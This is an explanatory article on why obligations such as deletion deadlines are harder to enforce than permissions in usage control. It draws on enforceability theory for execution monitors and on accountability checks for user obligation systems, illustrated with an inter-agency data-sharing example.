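# Why obligations are harder to enforce than permissions in usage control

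## What separates an obligation from a permission

Usage control is the part of computer security that deals with what happens to data after someone else has received it. It extends the older discipline of access control, which decides at the moment of a request who may open a file, query a database or run a program. Usage control adds rules about what the recipient may do with the data afterwards, what it must not do and what it has to do. Similar rules can govern a task that one party hands to another.

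The need arises wherever data leaves the party responsible for it, as when a hospital sends records to an insurer or a publisher sells an e-book. The International Data Spaces Association, which promotes data exchange between companies, wrote in a 2019 position paper that companies usually protect their data with access control alone, so a recipient who has passed that check can alter, copy and spread the data at will.

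### Three conditions on one record

Suppose agency A holds a citizen's record and agency B asks for a copy. A agrees on three conditions: the official making B's request is a statistician, the citizen is notified of the transfer, and B deletes the record within 90 days. A is the provider, the party that releases data or delegates a task and sets the conditions. B is the recipient, the party that must meet them. Requests for the record go through a reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses each one.

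A can check the official's post before it releases the record. Its monitor compares the credentials in the request with the rule and refuses the request if they do not match. Notice to the citizen is nearly as simple to enforce if it must go out before the release, because A can send the letter itself or hold the record until B shows proof of dispatch. Deletion is harder to enforce because it comes after the release, so no credential or receipt can prove it at the time of the request. A cannot wait for the deletion before it releases the record, since B would then have nothing to delete. All A can get in advance is a promise. When the promise falls due, the copy is on B's machines, A's monitor receives no requests concerning it, and A can no longer withhold the record to make B comply.

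A *permission* is a rule that allows an action, and a *prohibition* is a rule that forbids one. A monitor can apply either when someone asks to perform the action. A *provision* is a condition on the past or present that must hold before the provider grants access, such as the official's post. An *obligation*, or *duty*, is a condition on what a party does after the provider grants access, such as the deletion. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022) adds the *dispensation*, which waives an obligation. In its example, a person who owns the data need not delete it after use.

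The same act can be a provision or an obligation, depending on when it must be done. Notice to the citizen is a provision if A requires it before the release, and an obligation if B may send the letter in the following week. A's condition, as worded above, gives no date, so B could fairly read it either way. Treating it as a provision delays the release by a few days but lets A know that the citizen has been notified, whereas treating it as an obligation means A must rely on B to send the letter afterwards.

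### Duties to refrain

An obligation can also require the recipient to leave something undone. Suppose A adds that B must not pass the record on. If B's statisticians work on A's own server, through accounts that A administers, this duty turns into an ordinary access rule. Passing the record on takes an action, say an export or an e-mail with an attachment. The action begins with a request, the request reaches A's monitor, and the monitor refuses it. A needs no promise from B for any breach that has to start as a request. (A statistician who photographs the screen makes no request, and the monitor will not catch that.)

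Once B holds its own copy, the same words have a different effect, because B can forward the file from its own machine without A receiving any sign of it. *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) uses a ban on redistributing data as its example of a commitment whose breach the other party may be unable to observe. As Akaichi and Kirrane point out, different versions and derivations of the same data can also spread across a network, so A may have to worry about backups and extracts as well as the file it sent.

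A can try to regain control by placing a monitor on B's side. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu distinguish server-side from client-side reference monitors, and note that the client-side kind needs a trusted computing base, meaning hardware and software on the recipient's machine that the provider can rely on. They treat trust in such a monitor as a matter of degree that depends on the business. Digital rights management, which restricts copying of e-books and music, works this way. With such a monitor, "do not pass on" is an access rule again, because the monitor blocks B's attempt to forward the file.

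A monitor helps much less with the duty to delete. B breaches that duty by doing nothing, so there is no request for the monitor to refuse. A formal proof confirms that a monitor that can only allow and refuse actions cannot enforce a deadline; it would have to delete the record itself. Rewording the duty as a prohibition, such as "B must not keep the record longer than 90 days", does not help, because keeping a file requires no new action on day 91. To classify a condition, A has to ask what B would be doing at the moment of the breach, and whether that would pass through a monitor that A trusts.

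### One word, several meanings

The idea of tying duties to rights is older than the term usage control. In *Ensuring Integrity by Adding Obligations to Privileges*, Minsky and Lockman (1985) proposed privileges that carry obligations. Around 2000, other researchers worked on provisional authorisation. As Park and Sandhu recount, this meant that a grant of access was incomplete until the user had carried out some required action. Park and Sandhu's own general model also places the duty before the access, or at the latest during it.

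UCONABC, as they call it, bases each decision on three factors: authorisations, obligations and conditions. Authorisations compare attributes of the user and the object, for instance a security clearance with a classification. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or the load on the system. Obligations are acts that someone has to perform before or during the use. The rule for a pre-obligation is

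allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preB(*s*, *o*, *r*)

where *s* is the user, *o* the object and *r* the right that the user wants to exercise. A selection function first picks the acts that this request calls for, each of them a triple of who must act, on what, and how. A check of the history then returns true or false for each act, and preB is true only if all of them come out true. The arrow states a necessary condition, so other rules may still lead to a refusal. The person who has to act need not be the one who asks: a child who wants to join an online community may need a parent's agreement.

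For an ongoing obligation the triple gains a fourth element, a time or event that sets the rhythm, such as one click on an advertisement every 30 minutes. Access begins without any prior check, and the rule governs its end:

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onB(*s*, *o*, *r*)

If a user of a free, ad-funded internet connection closes the advertising window, the connection stops. Park and Sandhu don't specify how often the system checks whether the window is open.

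A could use both devices with B. It could release the record only after the official clicks a button to accept the terms of use. It could also let the official read the record on A's server only while a logging tool is running. If the tool stops, B loses access for the rest of the session, though not what the official has already read. In both cases, A can withhold something B wants when the duty falls due, but it has no such leverage when the 90 days run out on B's own copy.

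Park and Sandhu exclude "global obligations", such as a monthly usage report or the monthly bill for a metered music service, from their core model because these have no effect on the request that gave rise to them and can influence only later ones. The model does include "post-updates", such as adding an hour of listening to a member's account, but the system makes those entries itself and does not rely on the member. They also exclude "duties", tasks that an organisation assigns to people regardless of any request, because, they argue, these would add needless complexity. A could still treat the deletion as a global obligation and refuse B's next request if the first record is still there. That threat works only if B needs another record and A learns of the breach.

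Other authors focus on the later duties. Hilty and colleagues reserve the word "obligation" for conditions on the future and call conditions on the past or present "provisions", so they would not count the click on "Accept" as an obligation. In 2008, Katt and colleagues added post-obligations, which are acts due after the use has ended. Akaichi and Kirrane report that the Obligation Specification Language, a logic-based policy language, can express obligations due before, during or after use. XACML, a standard language for access policies, uses the word differently. In XACML, an obligation is something that the enforcement software, not B, must do when it carries out a decision, such as writing an entry in a log.

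Even specialists get these differences wrong. Akaichi and Kirrane illustrate Park and Sandhu's notion of an obligation with a marketing company that must delete downloaded data within 10 days, but the core model leaves out duties of that kind. A buyer who reads that a product "supports obligations" should ask who has to act and whether they must do so before, during or after access.

### What existing systems support

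In *Usage Control Enforcement* (2011), Nyre surveyed existing methods and found several promising mechanisms, but wanted reliable empirical evidence that they were appropriate and usable. Eleven years later, Akaichi and Kirrane compared 27 frameworks that combine a policy language with some means of enforcing it. Many support only obligations in XACML's sense, which the software fulfills internally. Others can withhold access until a user has fulfilled an obligation. Akaichi and Kirrane report that all but one of this second group handle post-obligations as well as those due earlier.

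That credit needs some caution, because the mechanism they describe only delays access or further use until the user has acted, when the system evaluates the policy again. The delay cannot affect the access that gave rise to a post-obligation, because that access is over. It can hold up the next access, which is the leverage Park and Sandhu had already described for global obligations.

Only eight of the 27 frameworks have detective mechanisms, which uncover breaches the system could not prevent. The comparison lists "execution actions" for seven of them, meaning things the system does by itself, such as logging an event or notifying a user. The eighth supports audits. Such a log helps A if it records what happens on B's machines and B cannot tamper with it, but a log on A's own server records nothing after the download.

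The developers also supplied little of the evidence that Nyre had asked for. Most of them measured how fast their system reached a decision or how much memory it used, and a few also analysed possible attacks. A provider can't tell from speed or memory figures how often recipients did what they had promised. Akaichi and Kirrane consider the lack of tools for verifying that the mechanisms work correctly a major drawback.

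*From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (Slabbinck, Termont and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built on Solid, a project for decentralised data storage on the web. The prototype replaces Solid's built-in access control with policies in ODRL, a World Wide Web Consortium standard language for writing permissions, prohibitions and obligations. A program that asks for a file is first refused and given a ticket. It takes the ticket and proof of its user's identity to an authorisation server, which evaluates the owner's policies. If at least one permission applies and no prohibition does, the server issues a token that opens the file, regardless of any obligations in the policies.

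Under this scheme, the policy language would let A write "delete after 90 days" into its policy, but B would never see it, because the authorisation server issues an opaque token and does not disclose the policy. B would also have no channel through which to report that it had deleted anything. Slabbinck and colleagues identify both gaps, with deletion after 24 hours as their example. They suggest embedding a policy in the token, so that the terms travel with the data, and adding an address to which recipients can send proof of fulfilment. A policy in the token would at least let B know its deadline. Proving that a file no longer exists is harder, and they do not specify what B could send as proof.

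## Deciding whether a duty can be enforced

Before releasing anything, a provider can work out whether it will be able to enforce a duty. The method comes from research on execution monitoring, which means watching a program's actions as it runs and stopping it before it breaks a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and the parts of an operating system that guard files all work this way. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) set out which rules such a mechanism can enforce. Later authors extended his answer to rules with deadlines and to monitors that can do more than stop a program.

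### How a monitor applies a rule

Suppose B's statisticians work on A's server, and A forbids them to send messages once they have opened the citizen's record. Schneider uses much the same rule, no sending after reading a file, to show how a monitor works. The monitor starts in a state that stands for "record not yet opened". When a statistician's program tries to send a message, the monitor intercepts the action before it takes effect and lets it through, because the rule allows sending in this state. The program then opens the record. The monitor allows that too, but moves to another state, "record opened". If the program now tries to send a message, the monitor stops the program before the message leaves, because the rule forbids sending in this state.

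At each step the monitor checks the *trace*, which is the sequence of events so far, and the action the program is about to take against the policy. It has no other information, so it cannot determine what the program will do afterwards or what it would have done with different data.

This restricts the policies that a monitor can enforce. Whether a trace complies must depend on that trace alone. A ban on leaking information about the record fails this requirement, because to find a leak A would have to compare the program's output with what it would have produced from a different record. A breach must also be impossible to repair, because the program may stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad trace continue until a later action corrects it. Finally, every breach must be detectable after a finite number of steps, since the monitor has to reject the trace at some point.

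A policy that meets all these requirements is a *safety property*. In symbols, a set of traces *P* is a safety property if, for every trace σ,

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ and τ is any continuation. Put in words, every trace that breaks the policy has a finite opening part after which nothing could make it comply. Schneider showed that a monitor which can only watch and stop a program cannot enforce any policy that is not a safety property. The converse does not hold. Some safety properties are unenforceable too, and duties with deadlines are among them.

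### Duties without a deadline

Suppose A requires B to delete the record but sets no deadline. If B still has the record after a year, it has not complied, but it has not broken the rule either, since it could still delete the record later. This is true however long B waits, so no finite trace can show a violation. The duty is therefore a *liveness property*, a policy for which every finite trace has some continuation that complies, rather than a safety property.

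In Schneider's example from online trade, once a customer has paid, the policy forbids the seller to do anything except provide the service. A monitor can enforce that by blocking every other action. But the seller can stop and keep the money, which leaves the monitor with nothing to block. A guarantee that every paying customer gets the service is not a safety property, so no monitor of this kind can provide it.

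If A could see the deletion, it could at least learn that B had complied. Xu and Fong (2012), in *The Specification and Compilation of Obligation Policies for Program Monitoring*, use the term *guarantee property* for a policy whose fulfilment can be seen at a definite point in the trace. One example is the duty to "return book eventually". A library knows when the book is back, but without a deadline it can never say that the borrower has failed. If B must delete the record by the end of day 90 and it is still on B's machines then, B has failed, and no later deletion can change that. The duty with its deadline is therefore a safety property.

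### The clock-tick argument

Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce every safety property by stopping the program. His example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property because a breach can be detected as soon as the wait exceeds the limit. But stopping the program does not prevent the breach, because the seconds go on passing. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

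Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a general test. They divide the actions in a trace into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can register but not prevent. Each passing unit of time adds an action called a tick to the trace, and ticks are only observable. They then compare two policies that look alike.

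The login policy forbids any login for at least 3 time units after a failure. Failures are only observable, since a monitor that could prevent them would have done so. Logins are controllable. Suppose the trace begins with a failure. The monitor cannot undo it, but it starts to count. One tick arrives, then another, and a user tries to log in. The monitor refuses. After one more tick the user tries again, and the monitor refuses again: the failure may have come just before the first tick, in which case 3 full units have not yet passed. After the fourth tick it lets the user in. Only a login can break this policy, and the monitor can refuse every login that would. (In the basic model the monitor stops the whole system. Basin and colleagues note that it could instead deny the one action and let the system try something else.)

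The delivery policy requires a delivery within 3 time units of each request. Suppose the trace begins with a request, which the monitor allows because a delivery can still follow. After three ticks without a delivery, the trace still complies because the system may deliver before the next tick. The fourth tick breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot block it. Deliveries are controllable in this model only in the sense that the monitor can block them, which would not help.

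The duty to delete has the same structure. A's release of the record corresponds to the request, and B's deletion corresponds to the delivery. If B has not deleted the record, the breach occurs at the tick that ends day 90. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions cannot prevent that tick.

### Could the monitor stop the system early?

The monitor could act before the deadline by stopping the system after the third tick, while the trace still complies. The delivery policy excuses a system that has stopped in the meantime, but whether stopping it early counts as enforcement depends on what "enforce" means.

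Basin and colleagues call a policy enforceable if there is an algorithm that can check the trace as it grows and meet four conditions:

- It gives an answer for every action that could follow an acceptable trace.
- It accepts the empty trace, so a system that has not yet done anything complies.
- It accepts every only-observable action that follows an acceptable trace, because the monitor could not prevent that action anyway.
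- The traces that it accepts at every step are exactly the traces that comply with the policy.

The last condition requires the monitor to be *sound*, meaning it prevents every execution that breaks the policy, and *transparent*, meaning it never stops an execution that complies.

Stopping the system after a request and three ticks violates transparency, because the system might still have delivered on time. The algorithm must therefore accept that sequence. It must then accept a fourth tick, because the monitor can observe a tick but not prevent it. But a request followed by four ticks and no delivery breaks the policy, so no algorithm can meet all the conditions. Basin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Apart from two technical requirements, on computability and the empty trace, a policy is enforceable exactly when every breach can be traced to an action that the monitor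 could have refused.

A provider might be willing to give up transparency. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, call enforcement "conservative" if it must be sound but need not be transparent. They observe that a conservative monitor can enforce any property, for instance by never letting the program do anything. A can do the equivalent by withholding the record, since B cannot be late in deleting a record it never received. This may be the right decision for very sensitive data, but A then has to do without the exchange.

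It is also debatable whether a stopped system should count as excused. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a policy under which a program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. In their model, a program that still holds the resource after eight steps does not yet satisfy the policy, although it could on the ninth. If it stops after the eighth, it has failed to satisfy the policy. Their reading suits data protection better, because if B closes its statistics office on day 60 and leaves the record on a disk in a cupboard, A would hardly say that B had met its duty.

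### Monitors that can act

The clock-tick argument depends on a monitor that can only stop things. Ligatti and colleagues treat a monitor as an editor of the program's stream of actions and compare editors with different powers. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue, while an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions. An *edit automaton* can do all of this. The power to insert actions matters most for duties. If a program is about to take its tenth step and still holds the resource, a monitor with this power can release the resource itself.

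Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, add these powers to the framework of controllable and observable actions. They sort events into *suppressable* ones, which the enforcer can prevent, *causable* ones, which it can bring about, and only-observable ones. In their running example, the enforcer can close a building's doors or keep them closed, but cannot hold them open, so opening a door is suppressable and closing it is causable. A knock is only observable, because it comes from a person outside the system. The enforcer can apply a rule that no door may open again between 2 and 5 time units after it last opened, since it can suppress the opening. Because it cannot suppress a knock, it cannot apply a rule that nobody ever knocks, even though that rule is a safety property.

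They adjust the definition of enforceability to match. Whatever events the system adds to a compliant trace, the enforcer must be able to suppress or cause events so that the result still complies.

To enforce a deadline, the enforcer also has to act when nothing else is happening. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, a later paper by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, allows it to send a command just before any clock tick. They apply this to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and formalise the right to erasure as a duty to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. In their example, the enforcer can suppress the use of data and cause its deletion, but can only observe consent and requests for deletion. If the data is still there as the deadline approaches, the enforcer orders the system to delete it, so the system meets its duty before the deadline passes.

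The command must arrive in time. If *t* is the interval between ticks, the model requires

*t* > δ_S + 2δ_SE + δ_E

where δ_S is the longest time the system needs to report its events and carry out the enforcer's commands, δ_SE the longest time a message takes between system and enforcer, and δ_E the longest time the enforcer needs to reach a decision. For a 90-day limit measured in daily ticks this should be easy to satisfy. It is harder for a machine that has to react within milliseconds.

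### When the action belongs to someone else

Deletion is causable in that example because the enforcer can control the system that holds the data. A has no such authority over B's machines. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may be unable to insert an action because it lacks a password or secret key that the action requires. B would have to give A's monitor an administrator account before A could delete anything there, and few organisations would agree to that for one record.

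A monitor that can prevent an action cannot always cause it. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, therefore sort actions into four kinds, those a monitor can both insert and suppress, only insert, only suppress, or only observe. They class sending an email as an action that a monitor can suppress but not insert. The monitor can block an email, but it cannot falsely report to the program that the email was sent, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because the reply has to come from someone outside its control.

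An event's classification therefore depends on whose monitor is involved. B can cause the deletion of its own copy, perhaps with software that automatically erases the file on day 90, but A cannot cause B's copy to be deleted. If a vendor claims that its product enforces deletion, A should ask whose machines it has to run on.

Xu and Fong suggest that people have long coped with unenforceable duties by adding deadlines, rewards and penalties. They describe the rule that a borrower must return a book in 3 weeks or pay $1 a day as perfectly enforceable. If the library can collect the fine, say from a deposit, it can make sure that the borrower either returns the book or pays, but it cannot make sure that the book comes back. Similarly, A can threaten to refuse B further records if B misses a deletion, but it cannot make sure that B deletes them. Unlike the library with a missing book, A also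 cannot discover a missed deletion by checking what it holds itself.

### Sorting the events in a duty

Software can check enforceability automatically for some policy languages. Basin and colleagues show that this is possible for policies in the form of finite-state automata, although the computation can become very expensive, and that it is impossible in general for the more expressive pushdown automata. Hublet, Basin and Krstić show that it is also impossible in general for their own language, in which policies can refer to data such as names and file numbers. Most duties between two organisations involve only a few events, and a provider can sort those by hand:

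1. List the event that starts the duty, the act that the duty requires or forbids, and the deadline if there is one.
2. For each event, ask whether your monitor can see it, prevent it or cause it, on the machines where it will happen.
3. Look up the result in the table below.

| The recipient must | The provider can guarantee this if it can | The provider can detect a breach if it can |
|---|---|---|
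| refrain from an act | see and prevent the act | see the act |
| perform an act by a deadline | cause the act in time | see whether the act has happened by the deadline |
| perform an act, with no deadline | cause the act, at a time of its own choosing | never; it can only confirm that the act has happened |

In each case the provider must also be able to see the event that starts the duty, or it will not know that the duty applies. If the provider meets neither of the conditions in a given row, it can't guarantee the duty or detect a breach, and has to rely on evidence from the recipient or a third party.

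Whether A can see B's actions needs the most care. Basin and colleagues assume that the observer can see every action in a policy, so their theory does not cover hidden events. If A cannot see B's deletions, A's trace is the same whether B deleted the record on day 80 or kept it. Partial visibility can also mislead A. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. A duty to act raises the opposite problem, because if B can fulfil it by a route that A does not watch, A may accuse B of a breach that never happened.

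When a duty has several parts, the provider should classify each part separately. Under Hublet, Lima and colleagues' rules for combined policies, an enforcer can bring about "delete the record and notify the citizen" if it can bring about both acts. It can prevent a combination by preventing one part. If B must never hold both the record and the key that links it to a name, A can enforce this by withholding the key, as long as B has no other source for it.

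A can tell when B must delete the record, because A sees the release that starts the 90 days. But the deletion takes place on B's disks, where A can neither see nor cause it, so A can neither guarantee the deletion nor detect a failure to delete. If B's statisticians use the record only in a workspace on A's server, A can delete the workspace on day 90 and guarantee that this copy is gone. If B keeps the file in a storage service that lets A view the list of files but not change it, A can detect that the file is still there after the deadline, but not whether B has made copies elsewhere.

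**Notifying.** Suppose B must send the citizen a letter within a week of the transfer. A can see the transfer, but it cannot make B write, and it will not see a letter that goes out with B's ordinary post. A breach would then go undetected unless the citizen complained, and a citizen who has not heard of the transfer has no reason to. If B has to send the letter through A's mail system, A can see at the end of the week whether it has gone. A copy to A is weaker evidence, because B could send the copy and forget the original. When it does not matter which agency writes, A can send the letter itself to guarantee that it goes out. Neither agency can guarantee that the citizen reads it, so a duty to make sure that the citizen "is aware" of the transfer depends on something neither agency may be able to see.

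**Reporting.** Suppose B must report each use of the record to A within a day. A receives the reports but cannot detect a missing one, because the uses happen on B's machines, where A cannot see them. If a month passes without a report, B may have left the record alone or may have used it every day.

A monthly report avoids this problem if B must also send one for months without any use. The duty then depends only on the date, so A will notice a missing report as soon as the deadline passes. A still cannot tell whether the figures are right, because they describe events on B's machines. If the uses take place on A's server, A can check the figures against its own log, but then it has little need for the report.

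## Writing a duty so that a breach is clear

Even a provider that can see everything on the recipient's machines may be unable to tell whether the recipient has broken a duty, because the wording can leave open who had to act, on what and by when. Suppose provider A's agreement with recipient B reads "the record will be deleted after 90 days". If A finds the record still there on day 100, B can answer that day 100 is after 90 days and that it will delete the record next week, or that deletion is the storage company's job. *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations* (Irwin, Yu and Winsborough, 2006) proposed a form for duties that leaves less room for such replies.

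### The parts of a duty

Irwin and colleagues write a duty as

obl(*s*, *a*, *O*, [*t*ₛ, *t*ₑ])

where *s* is the subject, meaning the party that must act, *a* is the action, *O* the objects it must act on, and [*t*ₛ, *t*ₑ] the time window for the action. If A releases the record on day 0, B's duty becomes obl(B, delete, record, [0, 90]). Such a duty is always in one of four states:

- *invalid*, if its deadline had already passed when the system assigned it
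- *pending*, until the subject acts or the deadline passes
- *fulfilled*, once the subject has performed the action within the window
- *violated*, if the deadline passes first

Only an action inside the window counts, so the opening date needs as much care as the deadline. If A set the window from day 60 to day 90 and B deleted the record on day 40, B would be in breach on day 90 because it had nothing left to delete once the window opened. If A only wants the record gone by day 90, the window should open on the day of release.

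The subject of a duty must also be someone whose actions the system cannot cause. Irwin and colleagues remark that an action the system could cause would be a system action, not a user's. If A's own server erases a workspace on day 90, B has no duty to perform, and the deletion belongs in the server's settings rather than in B's agreement.

Sometimes a provider can reword a duty so that a monitor can enforce it. According to Breaux, Antón and colleagues in *Enforceability vs. Accountability in Electronic Policies*, fulfilling the duty must be a condition of some permission, and using that permission must be the only way to break the duty. Their example is an employee who must classify documents by confidentiality before sharing them. The monitor refuses to share an unclassified document, and an employee who never shares a document does not break the duty. They call a policy "accountable"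 if a mechanism can only establish afterwards whether someone complied. A disk quota can be of either kind, depending on the file system. Some file systems refuse a write that would exceed the quota, while others can only detect the excess and then withdraw the right to write.

A could refuse B's next request while the old record remains. That fits this pattern only if the duty is written as "delete the old record before requesting a new one", which drops the 90-day deadline.

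### A conference with deadlines

Irwin and colleagues illustrate their model with a system for reviewing conference papers. Each rule gives an action, the condition under which someone may take it, and the duties that result. The program chair may assign a paper to any reviewer who is not among its authors, and that reviewer must then submit a review between 1 June and 15 July 2006. The rule for submitting a review is, in simplified notation,

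submit(*s*, *o*) ← reviewer(*s*) ∧ ¬author(*s*, *o*) : {obl(*s*, discuss, *o*, [22 July, 22 July]), obl(*s*, vote, *o*, [23 July, 23 July])}

Everything before the colon is an ordinary access rule. The braces hold the duties that a submission creates.

On 1 June the chair assigns three papers to Alice, who now has three pending duties. She submits her review of the first paper on 10 July. By the next day that duty counts as fulfilled, and under the rule she must discuss the paper on 22 July and vote on it on 23 July. (The worked example mentions only the discussion and dates it 23 July, which contradicts the rule.) If Alice has not reviewed the third paper by the end of 15 July, that duty is violated on 16 July. Bob, a reviewer without an assignment, has no duty to review the first paper but may do so. If he does, he too must attend the discussion and vote.

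### A security goal that a system can meet

A security policy normally divides a system's states into secure and insecure ones, and the reference monitor keeps the system in the secure ones. No monitor can guarantee that nobody will violate a duty, because Alice may simply not write her review, so a policy with duties needs a definition of a secure state other than the absence of violations. Irwin and colleagues therefore choose a goal within the system's control, which is that everyone has the rights needed to perform their duties.

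Rights change, however, and the monitor cannot predict how. If it refused every duty that its holder might become unable to perform, it would refuse nearly everything. A chief executive could not edit a file if doing so created a later duty, because the board might dismiss her before she performed it. Accepting every duty that its holder might become able to perform could leave a mailroom clerk with a task that only the chief executive may carry out, because the board might promote him in time.

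The compromise is to assume that everyone performs their duties and, for the moment, does nothing else that matters. A state is *accountable* if, on that assumption, every pending duty can be fulfilled. Whoever first fails to perform a duty is then at fault, since the system had given that person the means. (This is a property of a system's state and differs from Breaux and colleagues' "accountable policy".)

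The definition comes in two strengths. Take every state that the system can reach from the present one while people perform only their duties and miss none of them. For every duty still pending in such a state at time *t*, the system must satisfy

- strong accountability: *t*ₛ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*ₑ ⇒ some rule allows *s* to perform *a*
- weak accountability: *t* = *t*ₑ ⇒ some rule allows *s* to perform *a*

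Suppose Alice must read a file between times 10 and 20, and Bob must give her access to it between times 5 and 15. If Alice tries at time 12, she may fail even though Bob is not late, because he may wait until time 14. The state is therefore not strongly accountable. It is weakly accountable, because at time 20 Alice could fail only if Bob had neglected his duty. Irwin and colleagues recommend the strong version for a company with flexible hours, where the system cannot know when Alice will be at her desk. The weak version might suit a military base, where people are available when the rules require it.

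To stay in accountable states, the monitor has to refuse some actions that ordinary access rules would allow. Pontual (2011), in *Practical User Obligation Systems That Affect and Depend on Authorizations*, gives three grounds for refusal. The action may take away a right that someone needs for a pending duty. It may create a duty that its holder will have no right to perform. Or it may create a duty to change someone's rights in a way that would later block another person's duty. In one of Pontual's examples, a company suspends Bob's access rights during his compulsory holiday in July. When a manager tries to assign him a software test for that month, the system refuses at once, so the manager learns of the problem before July.

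### A duty that becomes impossible

B could run into the same trouble with A's record. Suppose a contractor looks after the file for B and must delete it by day 90, but his contract ends on day 60, when an administrator must close his account. Each duty is reasonable by itself. The contractor may wait until day 75 without being late, and the administrator is right to close the account on day 60. On day 90 the record is still there, and the contractor can no longer reach it. Neither of them has been negligent, because the mistake was in assigning both duties.

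An accountability check would have found this on day 0, because it covers the case where the contractor waits and the administrator acts on time. The monitor would then refuse whichever duty came second. B could move the contractor's deadline to day 59, keep his account open until the deletion, or give the task to a permanent employee. If the administrator may close the account on any day from 55 to 60, the contractor's deadline must be before day 55.

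A cannot run this check because it has no list of B's accounts and staff duties. It can still avoid the worst outcome by naming the agency as the subject of the duty and letting B decide who carries it out. The party that owes the duty then also controls the access rights.

The check covers only rights. Pontual leaves it to future work to ensure that the person is present and has the necessary resources. A contractor who has a valid account but is in hospital on day 90 would still pass the check.

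### How hard the check is

No algorithm can decide in general whether a state is accountable. Irwin and colleagues prove this with a duty to carry out one step of a computation, where each step creates the duty to carry out the next. If the computation halts, the last duty is impossible to perform. Deciding accountability would therefore mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do.

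The check becomes easy under three restrictions: performing a duty never creates another, people never lose a right once they have it, and the order of actions does not affect the result. The algorithm can then examine the worst case directly by assuming everybody else acts as late as possible. With *n* pending duties and *m* rules, the number of steps grows in proportion to *nm* for weak accountability and *n*²*m* for strong. Dropping any one restriction makes the problem co-NP-hard, so in practice the known methods can take exponentially long on bad cases.

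Real organisations do withdraw rights, as B does on day 60, so Irwin and colleagues also study a system that records who holds which right on which object. Duties in this system can grant or revoke those rights, but there are still no chains of duties. Checking strong accountability in this system takes on the order of *n*⁴*m*² steps. Weak accountability demands less of the system, but checking it is co-NP-hard because it allows the windows of dependent duties to overlap, so the algorithm has to work out which orders of events are possible.

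In a later talk, *Obligations that Require and Affect Authorizations*, Winsborough, Irwin and Yu reported that the algorithm for strong accountability in their first published version was incomplete, so it could reject states that were in fact accountable. This is a nuisance rather than a danger, because the monitor refuses some harmless requests but does not approve an impossible duty. An algorithm they had promised for weak accountability did not exist.

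Pontual then tested the idea in a system where rights depend on a person's role. His check for strong accountability took less than 8 milliseconds, even with more than 2,000 pending duties, which is fast enough to run at every request. His methods for weak accountability could handle between 200 and 2,000 duties in many cases. The strong version is therefore the better choice for most duties between two agencies, although it doesn't allow windows to overlap when one duty depends on another.

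### Repairing a broken plan

An accountable state ends if someone misses a duty that others depend on. *On the Management of User Obligations*, a paper from the same line of research, acknowledges that a monitor can reduce such losses but not prevent them all. An administrator also sometimes has to override the monitor, for instance to close the account of someone who has left.

Pontual describes four repairs, which the administrator can combine: remove the failed duty and every duty that needed its result, reschedule it, reassign it to someone else, or add a new duty that supplies the missing right. Rescheduling needs the most care. If the contractor's deletion moves from day 50 to day 70, it falls after his account closes, so the administrator has to move the closing too. Pontual's system identifies which pending duties a change may affect, so the administrator doesn't have to check them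 all.

When the monitor refuses an action, a planning program can search for a plan that would allow it. In Pontual's tests on constructed cases, the program found a plan in all but 18 of 403 trials. With 160 pending duties and ten desired actions, it needed about five minutes on the harder cases. That delay would frustrate someone waiting at a screen, but it matters little for a duty with 90 days to run.

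Restoring accountability also does not guarantee that B fulfills its duty. B can make its system accountable again by removing the deletion from its list of duties, even though the record is still on the disk. B may reschedule or reassign its internal tasks, but only A can change the duty that B owes to A.

### Duties that trigger further duties

Alice's review created a duty to discuss the paper. Pontual calls this *cascading* and gives a longer chain from a sales office, in which an assistant submits a purchase order, a clerk must then issue a cheque, and a manager must then check the order and approve the cheque.

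When one duty triggers another, the second deadline can be uncertain. For example, a task due between times 2 and 7 might create a second task that opens 10 units later and stays open for 5. If the system counts from when the first task is done, finishing at time 3 gives a window from 13 to 18, and finishing at time 6 gives one from 16 to 21, so the monitor would have to check every possibility. If it counts from the end of the first window instead, the second window is always 17 to 22. A could do the same by replacing "notify the citizen within a week of the deletion", which may fall due at almost any time up to day 97, with "notify the citizen between day 90 and day 97", which has one deadline that everybody knows in advance.

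Another problem with the conference rules is that the duties to discuss and vote arise only when a reviewer submits a review. If Alice never reviews the third paper, she never has to discuss it. Likewise, if B deletes nothing, it never owes the citizen a notice of deletion. As with the monthly report, A can avoid this by tying the duty to notify to a date or to the release of the record.

In Pontual's role-based system, checking even strong accountability becomes intractable when chains are unrestricted. He gets checks to run in under a tenth of a second by allowing only finite chains and duties that repeat at fixed intervals, such as a weekly log inspection.

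### Who is to blame

When a single duty fails in an accountable system, the person who had to perform it is at fault. When several fail, Winsborough and colleagues show that it may not be possible to tell who is at fault from the duties alone. In their example, Carol must send her boss a situation report. Alice and Bob, who work for her, each have a duty to prepare one, but neither does, so Carol has nothing to send. Either of them could have prevented her failure. The fault might be Alice's if such reports are her job and Bob was to write one only as an exercise, or Bob's if Alice had a family emergency and he had assured her that he would take care of it.

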